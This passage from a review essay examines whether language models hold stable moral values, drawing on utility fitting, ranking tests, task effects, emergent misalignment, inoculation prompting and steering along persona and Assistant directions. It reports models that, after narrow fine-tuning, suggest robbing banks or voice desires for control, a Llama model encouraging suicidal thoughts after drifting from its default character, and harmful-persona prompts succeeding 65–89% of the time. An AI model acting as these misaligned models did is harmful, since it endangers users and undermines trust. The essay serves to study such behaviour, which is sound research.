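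The researchers then looked for a set of values, or utilities, that would reproduce these percentages. They used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome varies a little each time the model considers it. The variation follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it prefers $x$ to $y$ is

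$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is a curve that equals 0.5 when the two means are the same and approaches 1 as the first pulls ahead.

Suppose three outcomes have means of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The model should then choose the first over the second 76% of the time, the second over the third 76% of the time, and the first over the third 92% of the time. If it instead preferred the third to the first, no choice of means could fit all three pairs. A good fit is therefore evidence that the model's choices follow one ranking, especially since the 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the method has only 1,000 numbers to adjust.

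Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted numbers predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for each model on each topic.

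The utilities also stayed similar when the questions were presented differently. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different labels for the options, and prompts with typing errors. They changed little when the question followed a long log of unrelated software work. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

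However, a model can rank asteroid strikes and free kayaks consistently without ranking harder moral choices consistently. Nearly any system that understands the sentences will rank an asteroid strike below a free kayak. The selection program favored close pairs, which made the test harder than a random sample of pairs would have. But the outcomes ranged over money, jobs, politics and disasters, and few of them set one moral concern against another.

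The method also depends on averaging over both orders of the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model answers "A" in both orders when it is indifferent and the prompt does not allow a tie. Treating such answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit much better across many models. If they are right, a choice that changes with the order of the options is compatible with a stable ranking in which the two are nearly equal.

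### A stricter test with seven kinds of wrong

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested moral choices directly and kept the two orders separate in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They took one-sentence descriptions of wrongs from a published database. Each wrong violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The wrongs were in six blocks of seven, ordered from most to least severe. In the fourth block, for example, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty).

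Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and for each pair a model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which situation was morally worse. The researchers read the probabilities of these two answers directly, so random sampling could not affect the results. With six blocks and two presentation orders, each model produced 12 sets of 21 probabilities.

They checked each set against three standards. A set fits a weak ranking if the seven wrongs can be ordered so that the model gives at least 50% to the higher-ranked wrong in every pair. It fits a decisive ranking if that figure is always at least 90%. It fits a mixture if the model's choices could come from drawing one of several complete rankings at random each time.

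#### Two invented cases

A set of choice probabilities can pass the test for a weak ranking and fail the test for a mixture, or the reverse. For three wrongs $x$, $y$ and $z$, the set consists of the probabilities that a model judges $x$ worse than $y$, $y$ worse than $z$, and $x$ worse than $z$.

In the first case they are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the model leans towards $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. This is a cycle, so no single order fits, but a mixture of orders does. The model could draw the order $xyz$ 40% of the time and each of the orders $yzx$, $zxy$ and $zyx$ 20% of the time. This would put $x$ above $y$ in 60% of draws, $y$ above $z$ in 60%, and $x$ above $z$ in 40%. Majority votes can form the same kind of cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

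In the second case the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55. All three are above one half and point to the order $xyz$, so a weak ranking fits. No mixture does. If $x$ is above $y$ in 90% of draws and $y$ is above $z$ in 90%, both must hold in at least 80% of them, and $x$ is above $z$ in every one of those. A probability of 0.55 is too low. In general, three wrongs fit a mixture only if

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

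for every way of assigning the letters. Here the sum is 1.25. With seven wrongs there are further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues had a computer look for a suitable blend of all 5,040 possible orders.

#### How many sets passed

| Model (12 sets each) | Weak ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
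| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

No model passed any of the tests on all 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices lack the structure that a claim of moral competence would require, though GPT-5.2 came close.

These results look much worse than those in *Utility Engineering*, but much of the gap comes from how the two teams count. Seven wrongs contain 35 groups of three, and one cycle in any group makes the whole set fail. If each group had an independent 1% chance of a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail. Wasson and colleagues list 39 cycles in 2,100 groups, or about 2%, and 15 of the 24 failing sets failed because of one cycle. If a model chose at random between the two wrongs in every pair, about a quarter of the groups would be cycles, and only 0.24% of sets would fit a weak ranking.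 Within one set of prompts, the choices were therefore far from random, and most of them fit some order.

The ranking changed from one set to another. Some of that change is harmless, because the wrongs in the second block are different acts from those in the first, and a person might think one act of disloyalty worse than an unfair act and another less bad. But swapping the two situations in a prompt doesn't change the acts, and in 26 of 30 comparisons the swap still changed either the ranking or the list of cycles. With the situations in their original order, Grok ranked physical care as the worst of the fourth block's wrongs and loyalty as the least bad. After the swap, loyalty was third and physical care sixth, so Grok now judged the bake sale worse than the squirrel.

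Large and small changes count equally toward the 26. In GPT-5.2's first block, the two rankings differed only in the order of authority and sanctity, which were adjacent. Grok's ranking almost completely reversed, as one would expect if position mattered more than content. If a model always chose the first situation, swapping the situations would reverse all its choices and therefore any ranking they implied.

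Mazeika and colleagues' account of indifference may apply here, but it would oddly imply that Grok is roughly indifferent between most of the seven wrongs in that block, including running over a squirrel for no reason and holding a bake sale. Whether or not the account applies, a forecaster can learn little about how Grok weighs these principles from a ranking based on a single presentation order.

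#### What pooling does to the answers

Researchers usually average a model's answers over many items before they describe its values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak-ranking test and the mixture test. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Gemini had not passed the mixture test on any individual set. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, meaning that averaging created a structure the choices lacked.

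They also report that the pooled rankings matched none of the separate ones. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not of GPT-5.2. In the detailed results, GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth block, in both presentation orders. Pooling therefore recovered an order that GPT-5.2 had actually used, though in only two of 12 sets.

Part of the effect is arithmetic, because an average of different probabilities is closer to 50% than the most extreme of them, and a set in which every probability is 50% fits a mixture of rankings. If several sets each fit a mixture, their average does too, so pooling can create this fit but never destroy it. Pooling can, however, either create or destroy a weak ranking. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in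 another. Each set fits a different order, but the averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle.

When Wasson and colleagues pooled their data, they averaged over both presentation orders and blocks. Averaging over presentation orders can remove a preference for one position, which is why Mazeika and colleagues do it. Averaging over blocks merges judgments about different acts and can hide real disagreement between those judgments. Because the two were done together, we can't tell from the result which one produced the tidy ranking. Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets, so someone could average over presentation order alone and rerun the tests on each block.

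The order of the principles in the pooled ranking is doubtful for another reason. In every block, human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty. In the most severe block, for instance, setting traps to kill stray cats scored 3.6 on the raters' severity scale, and an ambassador's jokes about Americans scored 2.8. A model that responded only to severity would also tend to put physical care first and loyalty last, even if it gave both principles equal weight.

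#### A cast of consistent characters

The mixture test can be used to check a simple version of the simulator view, in which each character a model might play ranks the seven wrongs consistently, and the chance of drawing a given character doesn't depend on which two wrongs appear in the prompt. If this version were true, the choice probabilities would fit a mixture of such rankings. In 47 of 60 sets they did not, so this version is false for most of these choices.

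Random slips would not explain why a set fails, because characters who ignored their rankings and guessed equally often on every pair would still produce a mixture of rankings. Two other things could explain it. First, the wrongs being compared might change which characters answer, so that a prompt about a courtroom brings out a different speaker from one about a blind date. A supporter of the simulator view could easily accept this, but a forecaster could then no longer work out the answer to a new pair from the answers to old ones. Second, a preference for the option in one position could push some probabilities up and others down, making a set fail even if the characters were consistent.

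A model whose choices are nearly certain can also fail the test by a small margin. In one set, Llama 4 gave at least 90% to the higher-ranked wrong in all 21 pairs and still failed. This could happen if it chose A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 each, but A over C with probability only 0.90, because a mixture of rankings would require at least 0.98. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, so a small miss counts as much as a large one. Their results are therefore better evidence against an exact mixture than against the general idea that a model can speak as different characters.

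Both readings depend on the first token of the answer. The researchers turned reasoning off in every model because they could not read that token's probabilities after a model had deliberated. They also had to leave out Claude because Anthropic does not provide these probabilities. Models that write out an argument before answering sometimes reach different conclusions, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would make the choices more orderly.

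### The same choices in five tasks

Neither study varied the task the model was doing when it chose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) presented choices like those in *Utility Engineering* as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. In a fifth condition, which they call neutral, the prompt contained only the question. None of the prompts assigned a persona. Each task prompt named the task in a line at the top and, after the options, told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B.

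The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 30B and two Llama 3 models, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. In the other, they compared 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, powers for AI systems and the model's own fate. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each task, with "no change" fixed at zero.

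The 50 outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across tasks, and rankings from two different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average. But one would expect roughly this much agreement from any competent respondent, since saving a life is better than receiving money, which is better than owing it. Trhlik and colleagues found more movement in individual outcomes. On average across the models, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, ranging from 44% for the smallest Llama model to 70% for Claude and Qwen.

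Rankings changed most between tasks where the moral questions were hardest, on outcomes about animals and human lives. World events, which included nuclear war, kept nearly the same ranks. Qwen's rankings of outcomes about human life in its two most different tasks correlated at only 0.42. In Claude's school essays, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. This happened for two regions in its video scripts and for none in the other three conditions. Those three included the bare question, so testing Claude with that question alone would have suggested that it always ranked preventing a death higher.

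#### How far the exchange rates moved

Utilities can also show how much more a model values one outcome than another. For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one fitted utility by the other in each of the five tasks, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. Since this figure compares the two most different tasks, it overstates how much the ratio changes when a user moves from one task to another. The ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55 between two tasks. When the researchers compared human lives with a fixed sum of money, the largest ratio was 1.89 times the smallest at the median.

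These ratios can exaggerate change. An outcome that a model barely prefers to "no change" has a utility close to zero, and when the denominator is that small, a slight shift in it can change the ratio enormously. This probably explains why the ratios for one pair in 20 changed by a factor of 38 or more. Noise in the fitting also pushes this factor above 1 even if nothing has changed, because it compares a maximum with a minimum. The median is less affected by very small denominators, but it would be easier to interpret alongside the same calculation for repeated runs of a single task.

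The ratios differ from the exchange rates that made *Utility Engineering* widely known, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated those rates by asking about different numbers of lives, fitting a curve to the utilities, and using it to estimate how many lives in one country were worth one in another. Trhlik and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that such figures would stay the same in a news article or a Reddit post, but it does not show how much they would change.

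Separate evidence suggests that models handle amounts less consistently than order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, a $50 payment should make her indifferent to swapping them. The models' answers departed widely from this rule, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The models were guessing somebody else's tastes in consumer goods, so their answers are only indirect evidence about a model's own moral priorities.

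#### What a task does to a choice

In the country experiment, switching tasks changed the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, far more often than rewording the prompt or changing the temperature did. The models came from three countries, and every one leaned further towards the richer countries of the Global North under the neutral prompt, and further towards the Global South in video scripts, than it did on average. This is the kind of if-then pattern that Mischel and Shoda described in people, and a forecaster could use it.

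This is a problem for the usual way of measuring a model's default, which is to ask bare questions. In the utility experiment, the neutral prompt was the most unusual condition after Reddit. The models' reasoning under it was formal and full of hedges, closer to a school essay than to a video script. Models seem to treat a bare question as a task of its own, so scores from bare questions describe one task among several, and possibly not a very typical one.

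It is less clear that the models' values changed. A model drafting a Reddit post may pick the option it thinks a Reddit post would defend, as a speechwriter picks arguments for a client. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user wants. The results on factual questions suggest that something besides values was involved. Which of two countries has the longer life expectancy does not depend on who will read the answer, yet the task significantly changed choices on democracy and life expectancy in 31% of comparisons, compared with 40% for the subjective questions.

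The result is mixed for the three views of what a model is. The broad order of preferences held across tasks, which fits the trait and persona selection views, but the finer choices changed with the task, which fits the simulator view better. People would want a moral profile to predict those finer choices, because they can already guess that a model prefers a cure for Alzheimer's disease to a nuclear war.

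### Shifts that a good judge would make

Some changes of context should change a moral decision, just as a judge should not give every theft the same sentence. A shift in a model's answers can therefore be a sign of competence as easily as of instability. Wasson and colleagues use a distinction between moral performance and moral competence from Haas and colleagues' *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Moral performance means giving appropriate answers, while moral competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A competent model would change its answer when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when only the order of two sentences does.

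According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues also argue that a model with many different users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments side by side. On this view, a single fixed ranking would be a defect in a general chatbot. Wasson and colleagues suggest that their mixture test could check for this pluralism, and that a system that has to follow a strict protocol should instead pass the test for a decisive ranking. But a model could pass the mixture test without being a good pluralist. A model that drew a ranking at random for each user would pass, but a Buddhist nurse who asks for advice presumably wants the answer to reflect her own commitments.

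#### Relatives, suffering and consequences

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed features of dilemmas that psychologists know to affect people's judgments. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages who can be saved only by killing the gang's leader. One variation replaced the hostages with "your family." Another added vivid details of suffering, such as terrified screams, and a third spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule. The researchers wrote up to three variations for each of 302 dilemmas with GPT-4o's help and checked them by hand. They asked 22 models to choose 60 times per version, varying the wording and the order of the options.

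Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, with most average shifts between 5 and 15 percentage points. Turning on reasoning in newer models made only a marginal difference, which is some evidence that such shifts are not limited to quick answers.

Strict and lenient models became more willing to break rules by about the same amount on average. When Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's willingness to break rules in the changed dilemmas against its willingness in the original ones, the slope was close to 1. This is the most encouraging result in this group of studies for using a general score, because a stable difference between models can survive a change that moves all of them. But a slope near 1 does not show how closely individual models follow the line, and an average over many dilemmas can stay steady while the answer to a particular dilemma flips.

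Whether the models were right to shift their judgments depends on the variation. Many people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, so a larger shift for family is defensible, though an impartial official should probably resist it. Screams add no information about who will live or die. Spelling out the benefit should make no difference to a judge who had already thought of it. A consideration can change people's judgments without giving them a good reason to change them, but Sauter and Schirmer call all three variations morally relevant because they shift human judgment.

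The models also reacted differently from the 132 people in their survey. Across 20 dilemmas, people's answers shifted most when the victims were relatives (12 points) and least when the benefit was spelled out (8 points). Most models' answers shifted most when the benefit was spelled out, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions. How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether its answers would shift as theirs did. Llama 3.1 70B matched people's answers to 45% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts under emotional wording had a slightly negative correlation with theirs. These correlations are rough because each is based on at most 20 dilemmas.

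#### A bad smell before a hard choice

Psychologists have long known that trivial surroundings can affect how people behave. In one experiment, shoppers were more helpful near a pleasant smell, and in another, the noise of a lawnmower made people less helpful. Some philosophers, known as situationists, take such findings as evidence that character explains less of human conduct than most people believe. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a story about a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before unrelated moral questions.

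Unpleasant stories made models more likely to break moral rules. The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. In scenarios with an obviously right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, its average probability of choosing the right action was more than 30 percentage points lower with an unpleasant story than with no story. But any story lowered this model's probability, even a cheerful one. Compared with a neutral story, unpleasant stories lowered the average by up to about 10 points in the models tested. This smaller figure is a better estimate of the effect of unpleasantness itself, because the larger one includes the effect of adding several hundred characters to the prompt.

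Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was much steadier. Unpleasant stories had no significant effect on its judgments of other people's conduct, whether the questions were brief or came from long posts about real disputes. In hard dilemmas, its answers after an unpleasant story did not differ significantly from its answers with no story. Unpleasant images moved the small models by only a point or two. The study is good evidence that small models are easily swayed, but it is weak evidence about leading ones. Larger models in the same family were sometimes more sensitive and sometimes less, so size alone may not explain GPT-4.1's steadiness.

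Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the effect in the easy scenarios but did not remove it. In one written argument, Qwen discussed what the person in the scenario was likely to do after a bad experience with a roommate, and suggested that he might be in a bad mood. The stories were in the second person and led into the dilemma with the word "Later," so the same "you" smelled the garbage and then faced the choice. On this reading, the story was relevant because it acted as a weak persona prompt, and the model predicted what an irritated person would do, although the researchers wanted to know what was right.

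That explanation does not cover the questions about other people, where the story came in the system prompt and had nothing to do with the person whose action the model was judging. Qwen still called actions wrong more often after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one, by more than 15 percentage points. It may have been playing someone who judged more harshly after the unpleasant experience. To test this, a researcher could give the experience to a named stranger who plays no part in the question. The effect should mostly disappear if the model was playing the person in the story, but remain if unpleasant words simply make harsh answers more likely.

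## What training fixes and what is represented inside the model

A model that answers a questionnaire consistently might have a single disposition that produces both its answers and its conduct, as a trait requires, or it might have learned each answer separately. Researchers can investigate this more directly in models than in people, either by training a model to change one kind of behavior and checking what else changes, or by altering the activity inside the network and observing what the model does.

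### One kind of bad behavior brings others with it

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

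Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on good advice did not become misaligned.

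Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. The model had only a score to learn from and no malicious text to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another persona, such as a "bad boy." The researchers suggest that the training drew on something already present in the network.

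These results suggest that the model's dispositions are linked. Bad tips about brakes don't mention bank robbery, so if each behavior had a separate cause, training on the tips should have changed only the model's advice about cars. According to the persona selection view, the dispositions are linked through the Assistant's character.

Harmful behaviors are linked more loosely than they would be if a single internal variable for evil controlled them all. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to show a character in one field and tested in others. Flattery and confident fabrication carried over strongly, and an evil character more weakly.

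### Asking for the bad behavior

Training on the same examples has a different effect if the prompt asks for the bad behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and removed it before testing. The models still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. The line also reduced the misalignment caused by a dataset of odd tastes in music and art, even though that dataset contained nothing harmful.

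Marks and colleagues explain this by treating training as evidence about the Assistant. In an invented example, a malicious character hides a flaw in its answer to an ordinary coding request 50% of the time, and a decent one does so 1% of the time. One flawed answer multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. If the user explicitly asks for flawed code, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, so the answer leaves the odds unchanged.

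This explanation implies that a prompt should work only if the model understands the prompt's reference to the behavior. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt with nearly the same wording but no mention of the flaw gave no protection. In another experiment, they taught a small Qwen model that a character called Alice writes in capital letters and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. Wichers and colleagues, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), compared many prompts in four settings. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

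However, inoculation does not remove the behavior. Tan and colleagues still got broadly misaligned answers from inoculated models with test prompts such as "You write insecure code." *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a model whose unsafe training examples came with an invented word meaning something like "quarantine." With an ordinary prompt, the model's misalignment rate was 0.21 on test questions similar to the training data and 0.17 on others. A prompt that mentioned quarantine raised these rates to 0.51 and 0.37.

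*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring the behavior back in two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The best predictor was how closely a prompt's effect on the network resembled that of the inoculation prompt, ahead of similarity in wording. The model's disposition therefore depends on the prompt, and a questionnaire with a bare prompt could miss it entirely.

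### How little training it takes

Emergent misalignment supports the idea that a model's dispositions are linked, but it also shows that a developer can easily change them all at once. Costa and Vicente measured this change in the four models they also tested with the moral questionnaire. GPT-4o scored the alignment of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

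| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that training on insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on the same amount of good health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, although neither dataset contained instructions to be good in general. But some bad behaviors stayed above their original level, and the copy retrained on health advice later wrote more insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code.

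A disposition can be a trait even if a few thousand training examples can replace it, just as a head injury can change someone's character without showing that they had none before. A forecaster only needs the dispositions to last between changes, and a deployed model's weights stay fixed until somebody trains it again. A moral profile would therefore belong to one version of a model, and a company that fine-tunes the model on its own data would have to measure the profile again.

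Training on insecure code may also damage the network's ability to play characters, as the loss of robustness described earlier suggests. Costa and Vicente recorded the internal states of Qwen3 235B as it played 1,000 characters. After training on insecure code, these states varied along fewer independent directions than in the original or the secure-code version. When GPT-4o trained on insecure code answered each item ten times as each character, the answers differed by at least four points, nearly the whole scale, for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and item. This happened for 2 combinations after training on secure code and for none in the original model. A single villain replacing the Assistant would not obviously cause these changes, so they may partly reflect a loss of control over which character answers.

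### Finding a direction in the network

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which one can treat as a point in space. Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to something meaningful. The usual method is to collect two sets of texts that differ in one respect and subtract their average activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{A}} - \bar h_{\text{B}}$$

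They can then measure how far any activation $h$ lies along the direction, or push the model along it while it writes, which researchers call steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards set A and a negative one pushes away. Unlike a correlation, steering can show that a direction affects behavior, but what the direction represents depends on how the researchers chose the two sets.

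In 2025 Chen and colleagues used this method to find "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process is automatic and needs only a written description of the trait. Developers can use the vectors to monitor a trait, suppress it, or detect that fine-tuning has changed it.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, system prompts and further training as ways to give 11 characters to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers then told the models to stop role-playing, the steered characters mostly persisted in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. The steered text could also become exaggerated to the point of nonsense, and a judge model found the trained characters' answers more coherent in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

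#### A feature for villains

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead of choosing a trait in advance. This second network describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They looked for the features that became more active after training on bad data, steered GPT-4o with 1,000 of them, and kept the ten with the greatest effect on misalignment.

The most effective feature is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona." Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the copies trained on bad data. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight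 models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned in models that had been well aligned, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

This comes close to the common cause that a trait requires. A single internal quantity rises after several different kinds of bad training and affects answers on many subjects, and reducing it partly reverses the damage. But it distinguishes a villain from an ordinary assistant, and does not explain the far subtler gap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on authority. Even for bad behavior, the toxic persona is only part of the cause. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which Wang and colleagues could increase with a feature for sarcasm.

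### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the models' activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated the main dimensions along which the roles differed. In all three models, the largest dimension ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and analyst, and the default Assistant was close to the reviewer and analyst end. It was nearer the middle on other dimensions. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

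Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When it was playing a debugger and was asked its name, Qwen normally identified itself as Qwen, but after steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience in software. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to misuse. Prompts that assign a harmful persona got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time without steering. For Qwen and Llama, Lu and colleagues then set a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis. Whenever an activation $h$ fell below it, they moved the activation back up, using an axis $v$ of length 1:

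$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

Part of the axis exists before post-training. When researchers applied it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the models more often continued "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. This fits the persona selection view.

#### Drift away from the default

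To study ordinary conversations, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users for up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a distressed simulated user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So the "drift" may be more a response to what the user has just written than a gradual loss of character, although the user's messages also tend to become more extreme as such a conversation goes on.

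A model can also move back toward the Assistant. In one case, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and the model readily gave unethical advice. Several practical questions about investing then brought it back to the Assistant's usual range, even though the original instruction was still in the conversation. When the user asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs. This is some evidence that the network tends to return to its default character, but it comes from a single conversation.

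A model's position on the axis is not a moral profile. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives many more harmful answers. Across the prompted roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers to a later question (0.39 to 0.52). The axis might still help a forecaster judge when a profile measured on the Assistant has stopped applying. Testing this would require giving the moral questionnaire at different positions on the axis. The models studied are mid-sized and either lack reasoning training or ran with reasoning turned off, so newer commercial systems may drift more or less than these did.

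### Directions for care, loyalty and authority

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examines seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the post-trained version of each. The researchers gave the models about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral foundations. To find the direction for a foundation such as loyalty, they took the average activations for its scenarios and subtracted the average for the other scenarios.

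They then checked whether these directions could sort Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. All five worked better than chance in every base model, but some only slightly (the published lower bound is 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Authority was generally the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest. Post-training had no consistent effect. For instance, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B.

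Steering changed answers to a newer version of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose steadily as the researchers steered the model further along the matching direction, and fell when they steered it the opposite way. Steering towards loyalty, authority or purity also tended to move answers on a related political question towards conservatism, as one would expect from research on people.

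The researchers measured each push relative to the size of the activations and found that general ability held up at ratios up to 0.20. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose by 1.42 points per unit of this ratio, so the largest push within that limit would raise it by about 0.28 points. For the base version, the slope was 0.41 and the corresponding increase would be about 0.08 points. The traditionalist persona raised authority scores by about two points, though in other models and on the older questionnaire. The comparison is therefore rough, but a few words about a character seem to change the scores much more than pushing along these directions does.

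### Why a representation is not yet a trait

A loyalty direction in a network could represent a subject of the text, or a kind of person who might be speaking, without affecting how the default character weighs loyalty against fairness. Similarly, a novelist who has never betrayed a friend can write convincingly about betrayal because she can imagine how disloyal people think, but we can't infer from this how loyal she is.

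The first of these is quite likely because of how the researchers found the moral directions. They contrasted scenarios about different kinds of wrong, so the direction for authority separates stories about disobedience from stories about other wrongs, such as cruelty. Pushing a model along that direction while it answers a questionnaire might make authority more prominent in the text it is processing, which could raise the ratings without changing any settled preference.

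Another reason for caution is that the base models already have all five directions, although they lack the default character that post-training creates. The directions are therefore part of the network's knowledge about morality. Post-training might use them to give the Assistant its values. The way it changes the directions is compatible with this, but these are changes in how well the network separates the concepts, not in how much weight the Assistant gives them.

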